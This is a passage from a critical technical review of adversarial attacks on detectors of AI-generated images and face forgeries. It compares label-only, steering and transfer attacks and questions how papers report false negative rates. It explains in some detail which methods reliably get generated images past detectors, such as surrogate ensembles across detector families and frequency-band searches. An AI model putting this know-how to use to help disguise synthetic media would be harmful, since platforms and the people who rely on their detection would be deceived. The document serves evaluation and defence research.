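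The FNR at a given FPR also depends on which photographs a researcher uses to set the threshold. Operators set it before an attack, using ordinary photographs. If a researcher sets it using photographs altered to look generated, the high scores of those photographs raise the threshold, and more generated images fall below it. In the example with four images, the threshold would have to be above 0.85 for the detector to classify both altered photographs as real. Altering the photographs would then account for part of the resulting FNR.

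Even a carefully chosen threshold only approximates the intended FPR. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) calculate how far the actual FPR can differ from the target for a system that checks whether an image came from one particular approved generator. With 10,000 images for setting the threshold and a target of 0.5%, the actual rate falls between 0.37% and 0.65% in 95% of cases. By the same calculation, a researcher who aims for 5% with 250 photographs could end up with a rate from about 3% to 8%. Two papers that report results "at 5% FPR" may therefore have used thresholds of quite different strictness.

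### Could anyone see the change?

An attack that ruins the picture isn't much use to the attacker, so papers usually measure how similar the altered image is to the original. Three measures are common:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a rescaled RMSE. With RMSE in steps out of 255, it is $20\log_{10}(255/\text{RMSE})$ decibels, and higher is better. FBA2D's RMSE limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to 20, 26 and 40 decibels.
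- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. Identical images score 1.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Researchers tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity, and identical images score 0.

PSNR, like RMSE, does not account for where in the image a change occurs. SSIM and LPIPS are more sensitive to location, but neither has a threshold at which a change is reliably invisible. Eddoubi and colleagues found that as the largest allowed change grew from 8 to 32 steps, SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.40. They describe the smaller change as less distorted but do not call any of their changes imperceptible.

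The gap between two attacks can also depend on the measure. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, the query attack's RMSE was about a sixth of the standard gradient attack's, but their SSIM values were much closer, at 0.943 and 0.917.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people notice such changes, by showing 127 participants original images and versions altered to fool an ordinary object classifier. All four attacks could change each colour value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps. Participants rated 82% of one attack's images as unaltered or only slightly altered, compared with 63%, 27% and 9% for the other three. The cap was therefore a very poor guide to what people would notice. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of all the images, including the unaltered ones, so a survey without unaltered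 images for comparison would exaggerate how visible the attacks are. The percentages may not carry over to detectors, because the researchers recruited mainly through student channels and the pictures were not AI-generated, but a ninefold difference under the same cap is hard to dismiss.

A quality limit can also decide whether an attack counts as successful at all. Yao and Juarez attacked their system with full access to its gradients and counted a success only if LPIPS stayed below a limit. In one test, which involved telling apart closely related generators, the rate depended on that limit as follows:

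| LPIPS limit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.53% |
| 0.25 | 23.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.10% |
| None | 77.64% |

Yao and Juarez use the 0.67% as their main result. But the attack was designed only to change the system's score, and they applied the LPIPS limit afterwards. An attack designed to keep LPIPS low as well might succeed more often under the strict limits, so 0.67% shouldn't be taken as the maximum.

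### Query counts that leave out the failures

Chen and colleagues (2023) follow the common practice of calculating the average and median number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make a weak attack appear to need few queries. Against one face forgery detector, the Boundary Attack succeeded on only 1.8% of faces, so its median of 14 queries covers only the few that were easy to disguise.

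The cost of failures can be large. When Chen and colleagues tried an older label-only attack called SignFlip on a commercial face forgery detector, it succeeded on 40% of faces, with an average of 92.8 queries per success and a limit of 1,000. If every failed attempt used the full 1,000 queries, the average over all faces was

$$0.4 \times 92.8 + 0.6 \times 1{,}000 \approx 637$$

That comes to almost 1,600 queries for each face that got through, 17 times the reported average. Plotting the FNR against the number of queries allowed, with every image included at every point, would be more informative.

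The stated query limit also needs checking. FBA2D says it restricts all attacks to 500 queries, but a table in its supplement lists averages between 501 and 728, so either those runs had a higher limit or the paper counted queries differently.

### How many images?

Suppose a detector misses 15 of 50 attacked images, or 30%. If the 50 are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true FNR runs from about 19% to 44%. With 150 misses out of 500, the interval narrows to between 26% and 34%. Even with no misses in 50, the true FNR could still be about 7%. Tests on commercial services are often as small as 50 images.

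The sample size for a flip rate is the number of generated images that the detector caught before the attack, which may be far smaller than the number in the test set. One detector tested in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* caught only 14 of 1,000. If an attack flipped all 14, the success rate would be 100%, but the lower end of its confidence interval would be about 78%.

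Budhkar and colleagues are unusual in giving intervals. They recalculated the FNR on 2,000 random resamples of their test images, which gave a range of 28.9% to 42.2% around their estimate of 35.6%. But their generated images came from only ten text prompts, with 100 images per prompt, and the attack worked better on some prompts than on others. Resampling images one by one treats them as independent, but the attack tends to have the same result on images of the same scene, so the interval is probably too narrow for new prompts.

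### When most pictures are real

Research test sets are often half real and half generated, while FBA2D notes that synthetic images are relatively scarce in the real world. The proportion of generated images doesn't affect the FNR, provided those images are of the same kind, but it does affect accuracy and precision (the share of flagged images that are generated).

Take detector A from the first example, which misses 10% of generated images normally and 82% under attack, and suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of photographs. If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 pictures are generated, as in the earlier example, the results are:

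| | No attack | All generated images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images caught | 900 | 180 |
| Generated images missed | 100 | 820 |
| Photographs wrongly flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Precision | 48% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.2% |

The attack multiplies the misses by eight, but overall accuracy on the platform falls by less than one percentage point, so an operator who monitored that figure might not notice the attack. On a balanced test set, the same detector's accuracy would fall from 94.5% to 58.5%.

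Precision figures from research are just as hard to apply to other settings. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on challenging test sets. On a balanced set, 70% precision means that the detector flags seven generated images for every three photographs it flags. If only 1% of pictures are generated, the same error rates give a precision of about 2%.

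Not every generated image will come from an attacker. If attackers had altered 100 of the platform's 1,000 generated images, the overall FNR would be 17%, between the low rate for unaltered images and the high rate for attacked ones. Those 100 might well be the images the platform most wants to catch, so it makes sense to report the two rates separately.

### What makes two false negative rates comparable

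A reader can compare the FNRs from two studies only if both state the following:

- The FNR before and after the attack on the same generated images, with the number of images and an interval. The study should say which generators made them and whether the detector trained on images from those generators.
- The threshold, and the FPR that it gives on unaltered photographs. If the study also attacks photographs, their error rate should be separate.
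- What the attacker could see, how many queries each image was allowed, and what happened to images that used them all up.
- The largest permitted change, with the measured distortion and preferably some judgements by people who hadn't seen the originals.
- The form in which the detector received the altered images. An attack can produce fractional colour values that an ordinary image file has to round off. Eddoubi and colleagues checked this for RAID and found that saving the images as PNG files changed the AUROC by at most 0.01, but a very small perturbation might not survive the rounding.

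For detector A, a usable report might read: "On 1,000 generated images, the FNR rose from 10% to 82% (95% interval 80% to 84%), at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered photographs. The attacker saw only labels and made at most 500 queries per image, and the RMSE of every change was below 0.01. We counted an image as caught if the attack ran out of queries."

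## How often do detectors fail when only their labels are visible?

The first study to attack detectors through their labels alone used manipulated faces, not wholly generated pictures. Chen and colleagues (2023) took frames from two collections of altered video, FaceForensics++ and CelebDF, and tried to make six detectors label the fake faces as real. Four were general-purpose networks trained to spot fakes, and the other two, F3Net and M2TR, also use frequency information. Before the attack, the detectors classified 93% to almost 100% of faces correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by about 13 steps out of 255 and make up to 10,000 queries per face.

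In eleven of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset, the attack made the detector label every fake face it was tried on as real. In the twelfth, EfficientNet on FaceForensics++, it succeeded on 97% of them. The attack was tried only on fakes that the detector had caught, and any fakes already missed would also count as false negatives, so the false negative rate was at least 97% in all twelve tests.

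### Twelve queries

The mean number of queries ranged from 13 to 283, and the median was 12 in seven of the twelve tests. The attack uses its first ten queries for a binary search and two more for each round after that. In those seven tests, the attack therefore ended after about one round for at least half the faces, and its success depended mostly on the starting image.

The binary search takes the difference between the fake face and the starting image, caps every value of that difference at a common maximum, and adds the result to the fake. It then lowers the maximum until the label is about to change. If the attack ends almost immediately, a faint imprint of a real face was nearly enough to change the label.

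Attacks didn't always need an adjusted starting image. Chen and colleagues adjusted theirs with a face recognition model, but they also ran the older SignFlip attack from an ordinary real face. SignFlip's median was 12 queries as well in five of the six tests on CelebDF. The adjustment helped more on FaceForensics++, where it cut the median for ResNet-50 from 50 queries to 12.

A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because some older attacks failed completely on detectors that others usually defeated. On FaceForensics++, HopSkipJump succeeded on 96% of the fake faces that EfficientNet had caught, while SignFlip and RayS succeeded on none. Against a vision transformer on CelebDF, RayS had a 100% success rate and HopSkipJump only 18%.

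The altered faces remained usable. In the attack on the Xception network, the typical change (RMSE) was about 6.5 steps, and a face recognition system matched 73.4% of the altered faces to the right person, compared with 73.8% of the unaltered fakes. The attack also got faces past a commercial detector run by Tencent, though less reliably.

A manipulated face is still mostly a real video frame, so a detector may rely on traces that a fully generated picture doesn't have. These results show that labels alone can be enough to defeat a detector that is over 90% accurate, but they don't give a false negative rate for detectors of generated images.

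### Wholly generated images

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors of generated images with their own attack, FBA2D, and compared it with six earlier label-only attacks. One of their two datasets contains ProGAN images and photographs from the LSUN collection. The other, GenImage, covers several generators, but they attacked only its Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The stated limit for every attack was 500 queries per image. The three distortion limits, RMSEs of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, correspond to about 26, 13 and 3 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

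The table gives FBA2D's success rates, in per cent, for seven of the nine detectors. CNNSpot is the Wang detector. Swin is a type of vision transformer, and the last three rows cover recent detectors designed for generated images.

| Detector | LSUN, 0.1 | LSUN, 0.05 | LSUN, 0.01 | GenImage, 0.1 | GenImage, 0.05 | GenImage, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 97.9 | 97.3 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 69.5 | 31.4 |
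| Vision transformer | 99.9 | 99.6 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| EfficientNet | 77.0 | 71.8 | 49.1 | 92.3 | 84.7 | 36.8 |
| Swin | 90.0 | 89.0 | 75.5 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 89.1 |
| PatchCraft | 88.5 | 87.5 | 74.2 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 86.8 |
| AIDE | 89.2 | 88.2 | 74.8 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 87.9 |
| Effort | 89.5 | 88.5 | 75.1 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 88.5 |

The last three rows need caution because PatchCraft, AIDE and Effort have different designs, yet their published rates are within three percentage points of Swin's for every attack in the comparison. For Triangle Attack, each detector's gap is almost constant across all three limits and both datasets. PatchCraft's rate is 1.2 to 1.4 points below Swin's, AIDE's is 0.6 to 0.7 below, and Effort's is 0.3 to 0.4 below. Separate experiments rarely agree so closely, and the paper doesn't comment on it. Until someone repeats the tests, it is safer to treat the four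 rows as one result.

Across the other six detectors (Swin, the three above it in the table, MobileNet and DenseNet), average attack success on LSUN falls from 93% at the loosest limit to 92% and then 77% as the limit tightens. On GenImage it falls from 95% to 85% and then 52%. The authors suggest that GenImage is harder because Stable Diffusion is a more powerful generator than ProGAN. However, FBA2D does better against Swin on GenImage than on LSUN, which doesn't fit that explanation.

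Most of the earlier attacks almost always fail at the strictest limit. Three of them, OPT, Sign-OPT and the newer ADBA, never exceed a 4% success rate at that limit. GeoDA and Triangle Attack succeed more often, and against the vision transformer on GenImage, Triangle Attack outperforms FBA2D at all three limits.

The comparison may also favour FBA2D. A supplementary table lists its average query counts as 501 to 728, above the stated cap of 500. If the other attacks stopped at 500, the extra queries could explain part of FBA2D's lead. The paper also leaves out the number of images attacked and the detectors' error rates before the attack, so its success rates have no confidence intervals and don't convert exactly into false negative rates.

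### Generated images and photographs separately

FBA2D's headline rates average the results for generated images and photographs, and only the experiments on frequency bands report the two separately. One of those bands, the lowest 10% of frequencies, is the one that Triangle Attack normally searches, and averaging its two rates reproduces Triangle Attack's headline figures on LSUN to within about a percentage point. This makes it possible to take the headline rates apart:

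| Detector | RMSE limit | Headline | Photographs flipped | Generated images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 0.1 | 76.6% | 53.3% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 67.3% | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| | 0.01 | 31.0% | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| MobileNet | 0.1 | 93.1% | 86% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 88.9% | 81% | 97% |
| | 0.01 | 36.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Vision transformer | 0.1 | 99.0% | 98% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 98.5% | 97% | 100% |
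| | 0.01 | 73.1% | 92% | 53% |

For CNNSpot, the headline figure greatly understates the false negative problem. At the middle limit, only 1% of generated images withstood the attack, but a reader would infer from the headline figure of 67.3% that a third did. For the vision transformer at the strictest limit, the headline figure overstates the problem, because the attack changed the detector's label for 92% of photographs but only 53% of generated images.

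These are also the clearest label-only results for generated images, because Triangle Attack needs only a real photograph to start from and no second detector. With a stated 500 queries and an RMSE limit of 13 steps, it flipped the labels of 97% to 100% of generated images on all three detectors. With a limit of 3 steps, it flipped 35% to 53%. Searching the lowest 20% of frequencies raised this to 69% to 84%.

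The paper doesn't report the full FBA2D attack's results separately for photographs and generated images. If its headline rates are also equal averages of the two, they still bound the rate for generated images. Against CNNSpot on LSUN at the strictest limit, the headline rate is 90.9%, so at least 81.8% of generated images must have flipped, even if every photograph did. On GenImage, the corresponding headline rate is 31.4%, so the rate for generated images could be anything from zero to 62.8%.

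Overall success rates near 50% are even less informative about false negatives. At the loosest limit on LSUN, ADBA's success rate is between 48% and 50% against all nine detectors. An attack that flipped the label of every image in one class and none in the other would score 50%. The false negative rate could therefore be near 100% if the generated images flipped, or almost unchanged if the photographs did.

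The split also helps show how much of FBA2D's success comes from its surrogate detector. Against CNNSpot at the strictest limit, the best frequency bands alone flipped 69% of generated images and 15% of photographs, an average of 42%. The full attack, which also starts from an image altered to fool the surrogate, reached 91%, so most of the gain over Triangle Attack's 31% seems to come from the surrogate. Against the vision transformer, the bands alone averaged 86% and the full attack reached 78%, so the surrogate's starting image appears to have lowered the success rate.

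### A weaker result with the same number of queries

Mavali and colleagues also allowed 500 queries per image, but their query attack did much less damage. At a 5% false positive rate, it raised the average false negative rate of four detectors from 40.3% to 68.1%. The share of generated images caught fell by a little under half, from 59.7% to 31.9%. Part of the change may have come from the photographs, which Mavali and colleagues also altered.

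The paper gives two different figures for average AUROC after this attack. A summary table shows a drop from 87.5 to 73.8, while the text gives 64.9 after the attack. The results for each dataset also average 64.9. The 31.9% comes from the summary table, so it may be wrong too.

The effect varied widely between detectors and datasets. The Corvi detector's AUROC fell only from 100 to 98.5 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator it was trained on. On Chameleon, a collection of generated images that people had mistaken for photographs, it fell from 63.0 to 24.6. The attack reduced UnivFD's AUROC on the Stable Diffusion images from 95.9 to 64.1.

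Mavali and colleagues write that query attacks use "the returned labels or confidence scores" but don't say which their own attack used, though their formula suggests scores. The attack adds random noise to the image, measures how much each noisy copy changes the detector's loss (a number computed from the score), and uses the results to estimate a gradient. With labels alone, this method would provide almost no information about an image far from the decision boundary.

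The method comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which also describes a version for attackers who see only labels. That version starts from an image of the desired class and replaces the missing score with the share of noisy copies that keep the desired label. Mavali and colleagues describe neither step, so their attack almost certainly used scores. Their attacker had more information than FBA2D's but did worse.

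### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Chen and colleagues (2023) | FBA2D | Mavali and colleagues, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output used | Label | Label | Almost certainly the score |
| Starting image | Real face, adjusted with a face recognition model | Image altered to fool a surrogate, or an image of the other class | The image under attack |
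| Query limit | 10,000 | 500 (stated) | 500 |
| Distortion limit | 13 steps per colour value | RMSE of 26, 13 or 3 steps | 8 steps per colour value |
| Result | 97% to 100% of fakes flipped | 31% to 99.9% of images flipped, both classes combined | FNR up from 40.3% to 68.1% |

The much higher query limit in the face study explains little. In eight of its twelve tests, successful attacks took a mean of 40 queries or fewer, so at most 8% of them can have taken more than 500.

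The starting image probably matters more. Mavali and colleagues' attack starts with the generated image and lowers its score step by step, so it fails if the queries run out before the score crosses the threshold. The label-only attacks start with an image that the detector already labels as real, and they only have to reduce how much it differs from the generated image.

The search was also slow. Each gradient estimate in Mavali and colleagues' attack took 50 queries, so 500 queries allowed at most ten steps, each only very roughly in the right direction. Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack on an ImageNet classifier needed a median of 11,550 queries, and their label-only version needed 2.7 million. Those attacks had to produce one particular label out of 1,000, which is harder than turning "generated" into "real", but 500 queries is still far fewer than either needed. Mavali and colleagues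 attribute their weak result to the small query budget and the sampling strategy.

FBA2D's more economical search shows that the 2.7 million queries reflect one early method, not a minimum for attacks that see only labels.

FBA2D's two looser distortion limits also favour it. They allow an RMSE of 13 and 26 steps, while no image within Mavali and colleagues' cap of 8 steps can have an RMSE above 8. Only FBA2D's strictest limit, 3 steps, is below that maximum. Mavali and colleagues' attack also seems to have altered some images heavily and others barely. That could explain why its average peak signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of less than one step, although its mean perturbation was three quarters of that of the standard gradient attack.

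The two studies have no detector in common and measure failure differently, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed. Running Triangle Attack on UnivFD or DRCT, with Mavali and colleagues' images and their cap of 8 steps, would answer much of this question.

### Steering the generator with labels

An attacker who generates an image doesn't have to alter it afterwards to fool a detector. In *PolyJuice Makes It Real*, Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues (2025) used a detector's labels to steer the image generator. Their study appeared a few months before FBA2D, which was presented as the first label-only attack on detectors of generated images. FBA2D may still be the first such attack to alter finished images.

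PolyJuice collects images from one generator and sorts them by the detector's label. The images that the detector missed tend to lie in a different part of the generator's latent space (the compressed representation in which it builds a picture) from those it caught. PolyJuice calculates the direction from the caught images to the missed ones at each step of generation, then shifts every new image slightly in that direction as the generator produces it.

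Dehdashtian and colleagues tested UnivFD and a newer detector called RINE on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of another generator, FLUX. They generated 1,000 test images for each setting, at three resolutions, and defined success as the false negative rate, so their results need no conversion:

| Generator and image size | UnivFD, no steering | UnivFD, steered | RINE, no steering | RINE, steered |
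|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 256 × 256 | 12.8% | 80.6% | 15.3% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1024 × 1024 | 59.3% | 93.3% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| FLUX [dev], 1024 × 1024 | 75.6% | 98.4% | 82.4% | 94.9% |
| Average of all nine settings | 59.6% | 89.4% | 53.7% | 91.7% |

Even without an attack, UnivFD missed 59.6% of the images on average, although the researchers had adjusted its threshold using images from these generators. Steering then caused it to miss most of the rest. The first row is the clearest evidence for the attack because both detectors had worked well there before steering.

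The method needs no queries for each new image, but preparing it takes many. For each pair of generator and detector, Dehdashtian and colleagues used 20,000 images that the detector caught and 20,000 that it missed. UnivFD missed only 12.8% of the small Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, so an attacker would have to submit about 156,000 of them to find 20,000 misses. The researchers computed the directions from small images and reused them at larger sizes to avoid repeating the work. Limiting queries per image wouldn't stop this attack, though limiting queries per user might.

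PolyJuice has no perturbation budget because there is no original picture to stay close to. It suits someone who wants any convincing picture of a scene, but not someone who needs a particular generated image to pass the detector without visible changes. Its false negative rates therefore can't be used to rank it against FBA2D.

### How much evidence there is

Research from 2026 has added little to these label-only results, and most of it studies attackers who have different information. TIGA, which also steers a generator, uses the target's confidence scores. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) measures how many generated images detectors still catch at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which gives the false negative rate directly, but it tests white-box and transfer attacks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) gives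 the attacker full access to one detector and then tests the altered images on others. *GuidedRay* restricts the attacker to labels, but its targets are ordinary image classifiers.

Only three published studies appear to have tested detectors with label-only attacks: one on manipulated faces, one on altered generated images and one on steered generators. The newest generators they cover, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, date from 2024. The evidence that an attacker who sees only labels can defeat a detector of generated images by making small changes to a finished picture comes mainly from FBA2D, which has missing sample sizes, inconsistent query counts and closely matching rows. FBA2D's most useful figures, the separate rates for generated images, cover only three detectors and images from ProGAN, a generator that was already old when the study began.

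## Does hiding the score, or the whole detector, protect it?

A company that runs a detector can return a confidence score, return only a label, or prevent outsiders from querying it. Each successive option gives an attacker less information, but in experiments this often doesn't lower the false negative rate under attack. Attackers who never queried the target but had a similar detector have caused some of the highest failure rates so far.

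### An attack prepared elsewhere

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, considered a social network or dating site that screens portrait photos with a private detector. The attacker can't compute the detector's gradients but knows roughly what type of detector it is. Carlini and Farid used the Wang detector as the target and trained a surrogate, a smaller network with a simpler training procedure. The surrogate was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with the target's 0.96.

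They altered generated images to fool the surrogate, changing no colour value by more than one step out of 255. This cut the surrogate's AUROC to 0.003. On the same images, the target's AUROC fell to 0.22, from the 0.95 given in the paper's abstract. The attack left photographs unaltered, so with an AUROC this low, adjusting the threshold wouldn't have helped much.

However, the surrogate and the target were convolutional networks of the same family, and both were trained on ProGAN images. Later studies tested how much an attack depends on such similarities.

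### Why a change carries over

Most transfer attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack in Mavali and colleagues' experiments. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that increases the surrogate's error, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats this about ten times. The attacker doesn't use the target detector until submitting the finished image.

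Carlini and Farid attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries. Detectors that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between real and generated images, so a change that crosses one detector's boundary often crosses another's. But the surrogate's gradient also reflects quirks that the target doesn't share, and exploiting those quirks doesn't help fool the target.

Averaging over several surrogates reduces the waste. If the attacker has $M$ surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ within the cap $\epsilon$ that makes them most wrong on average:

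$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the image's true label and $L$ is the loss, which grows as a detector's score moves away from $y$.

A simplified example shows the size of the benefit. Suppose every detector's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between any two detectors' gradients is then 0.1. When the attacker averages the gradients of $M$ surrogates, the shared part keeps its length but the private part shrinks to $3/\sqrt{M}$, and the cosine with the target's gradient becomes

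$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10\,(1+9/M)}}$$

Three surrogates raise it to 0.16 and six to 0.2. More surrogates can't raise it above 0.32, because they don't reveal the part of the direction that is unique to the target. Even 0.1 is useful, because an attacker with only labels would need about 2,400 queries to estimate the direction that well for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, according to the earlier formula for label-only searches.

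Two detectors that use CLIP have more in common with each other than with a convolutional network trained from scratch, so a second CLIP-based surrogate helps an attacker less than an unrelated one would.

The Diverse Input attack works on the same principle. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes or otherwise transforms the image before computing the gradient. Most of these steps don't reinforce changes that work only at exact pixel positions, so the final changes depend less on the details of one surrogate.

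Running the attack for longer helps little. Eddoubi and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 changed their results by at most 4.6 percentage points. They used 10 steps partly because longer runs tend to fit the changes to the image too closely to the surrogate models.

### Making one surrogate act like several

An attacker with only one surrogate can imitate a group of them. Diao and colleagues developed an attack that does this and tested it on 17 detectors. At each step, the attack converts the image to frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a random factor, converts the result back and computes the surrogate's gradient. Detectors depend on different frequencies, so the random factors simulate detectors with other sensitivities. The attack also attaches a few small networks to the surrogate's features, trains each to a slightly different solution, and averages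 their gradients. This approach is Bayesian, meaning that it uses a range of plausible models instead of one best model. It leaves the original surrogate unchanged, so the attacker does not need to retrain it.

With a cap of 8 steps out of 255, the new attack flipped the labels of 50.5% of images on average across two datasets and two surrogates, while PGD flipped 42%. The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. On the ProGAN dataset, the new attack flipped 69% on average with the Wang detector as surrogate and 34% with MobileNet.

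These averages combine photographs and generated images, and the separate figures for generated images are much worse for the detectors. The table gives results for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, apparently with the Wang detector as the surrogate:

| Target | Both classes flipped | Generated images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| MobileNet | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| Swin | 51.2% | 97.9% |
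| EfficientNet | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Vision transformer | 21.1% | 42.1% |

The attack got almost every generated image past Swin but left nearly all photographs labelled "real", which is why Swin's combined rate is 51%. Swin and the vision transformer had caught over 99% of this generator's unaltered images, so their flip rates on generated images are close to false negative rates: about 98% for Swin and 42% for the vision transformer. The attacker had no contact with either detector.

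UnivFD was a harder target than the vision transformer. On the ProGAN dataset, the attack flipped 99% of generated images on GramNet, which analyses texture, and 86% on LGrad, which analyses gradients from another network. It flipped only 1.7% on UnivFD.

### Transfer follows families

UnivFD's result could mean that CLIP-based detectors are robust, or only that convolutional surrogates work poorly against them. Eddoubi and colleagues tested every pairing of seven detectors as surrogate and target, and their results support the second explanation. The table gives the relative fall in AUROC, in per cent, for five of the seven, with attacks capped at 16 steps. Where the surrogate and the target are the same detector, the attacker had full access. The table includes two versions of DRCT, one built on CLIP and the other on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

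| Surrogate | Wang | Corvi | DRCT, ConvNeXt | UnivFD | DRCT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 100 | 93.3 | 65.9 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Corvi | 99.3 | 100 | 90.8 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| DRCT, ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 7.7 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| UnivFD | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 100 | 95.3 |
| DRCT, CLIP | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 91.6 | 100 |
| All except the target | 73.5 | 87.0 | 78.2 | 86.5 | 97.6 |

An attack prepared on one CLIP-based detector ruins the other but barely affects Wang or Corvi. Attacks prepared on Wang or Corvi show the reverse pattern. Every attack prepared on a single surrogate left at least one of the other six detectors almost unaffected, with a fall of 7.5% or less. An operator who tested a detector against one badly chosen surrogate could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

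Transfer can also work in only one direction. Corvi is an excellent surrogate for the ConvNeXt version of DRCT, but that detector is a poor surrogate for Corvi. Mavali and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a cap of 8 steps and a version of Corvi trained on different images. Attacks prepared on Corvi cut the AUROC of DRCT's ConvNeXt version from 85.6 to 0.7, while attacks in the other direction cut Corvi's only from 85.4 to 76.4. Neither team explains the asymmetry. A shared family evidently doesn't fully explain transfer, since all three of these detectors are convolutional.

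### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's family can use surrogates from several families. The last row of the table shows such an attack, which Eddoubi and colleagues prepared for each target on the other six detectors. It reduced AUROC by between 54.7% and 97.6% across the seven targets. Against Wang, the six surrogates together were less effective than Corvi alone, but an attacker would have to know in advance to choose Corvi. The attack also worked on images from 11 further generators, with average falls of between 39.8% and 97.1%.

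Mavali and colleagues compared five attacks, each capped at 8 steps, on four detectors (Corvi, UnivFD and the two versions of DRCT). The three datasets were Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, GPT-4o images and Chameleon. For the ensemble attacks, they used every detector except the target as surrogates. The paper's two sets of averages differ for most of the other attacks as well as the query attack. The false negative rates in the table here are from the paper's main results table.

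| Attack | Average AUROC, main table | Average AUROC, running text | FNR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 87.5 | 40.3% |
| PGD, one surrogate | 48.8 | 48.8 | 81.8% |
| PGD, three surrogates | 0.1 | 14.0 | 100% |
| Three surrogates, varied input | 0.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| One pattern for all images | 7.6 | 36.8 | 99.8% |
| Up to 500 queries to the target | 73.8 | 64.9 | 68.1% |

The figures in the running text match the dataset-by-dataset results in the paper's appendix, but the main table differs. For the three-surrogate attack, nearly all the difference comes from Corvi, whose AUROC is 0.0 in the main table and averages 50.3 in the appendix. It's therefore unclear whether the attack reduced Corvi's AUROC to zero or to about chance. In both versions, the varied-input attack lowers the average AUROC to 2 or less, and the attacks that never contact the target are far more effective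 than the one that queries it.

Mavali and colleagues also altered the photographs used to set the threshold, which may inflate these false negative rates. Accuracy at a fixed threshold avoids this problem. At a threshold of 0.5, UnivFD's accuracy under the three-surrogate attack was 0.6%. Half the images were generated, so even if every correct label was on a generated image, UnivFD missed 98.8% of the generated images. Its AUROC was zero in both sets of results.

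Diao and colleagues had got almost no generated images past UnivFD with the same cap. The two teams trained UnivFD on different images, but the gap probably arose mainly because Mavali and colleagues' surrogates included the CLIP version of DRCT, which is related to UnivFD. On its own, that surrogate cut UnivFD's AUROC from 91.4 to 18.0, while the two convolutional surrogates left it at 77.5 and 80.5.

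Using three surrogates didn't make the changes more visible: the RMSE was about 5 steps, the same as with one. Varying the input raised the RMSE to nearly 7 steps and worsened the LPIPS from 0.092 to 0.161. The single pattern for all images is less reliable, but an attacker can compute it once, share it, and add it to any picture.

More surrogates don't always help. When Diao and colleagues ran an older ensemble attack using the Wang detector, a vision transformer and a frequency-based detector as surrogates, it flipped only 12.7% of images on other detectors. They suggest that the three surrogates' decision boundaries differ so much that averaging weakened the attack. But the attack had already failed before transfer, flipping just 9.7% of images on the Wang detector, one of its own surrogates.

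Gradient masking, as Diao and colleagues call it, is a likely contributor. A detector's gradient can be close to zero at the unaltered image, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. Starting from a randomly shifted copy avoids this problem. In their tests with the Wang detector as the only surrogate, a random start raised the transfer rate of a momentum-based attack from 40.4% to 58.6%. A detector can therefore resist a weak transfer attack for reasons that disappear after a small correction to the attack.

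The targets in these ensemble experiments were only partly secret, because many of the detectors shared training data. Mavali and colleagues' four detectors were all trained on the same set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and four of the seven detectors in RAID were trained on another shared set. A private detector with its own training data might have less in common with the attacker's surrogates.

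### Detectors outside the set

RAID allows a test of this. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four generators, and altered each with three attack methods at three caps, which gave 216,000 altered images. All seven detectors served as surrogates. The researchers then ran nine other detectors on the images. Five were recent detectors that other teams had trained independently. For the remaining four, Eddoubi and colleagues trained one linear layer on top of an existing image network, using the same collection of images as for the retrained surrogates. These are the results with PGD and a cap of 16 steps:

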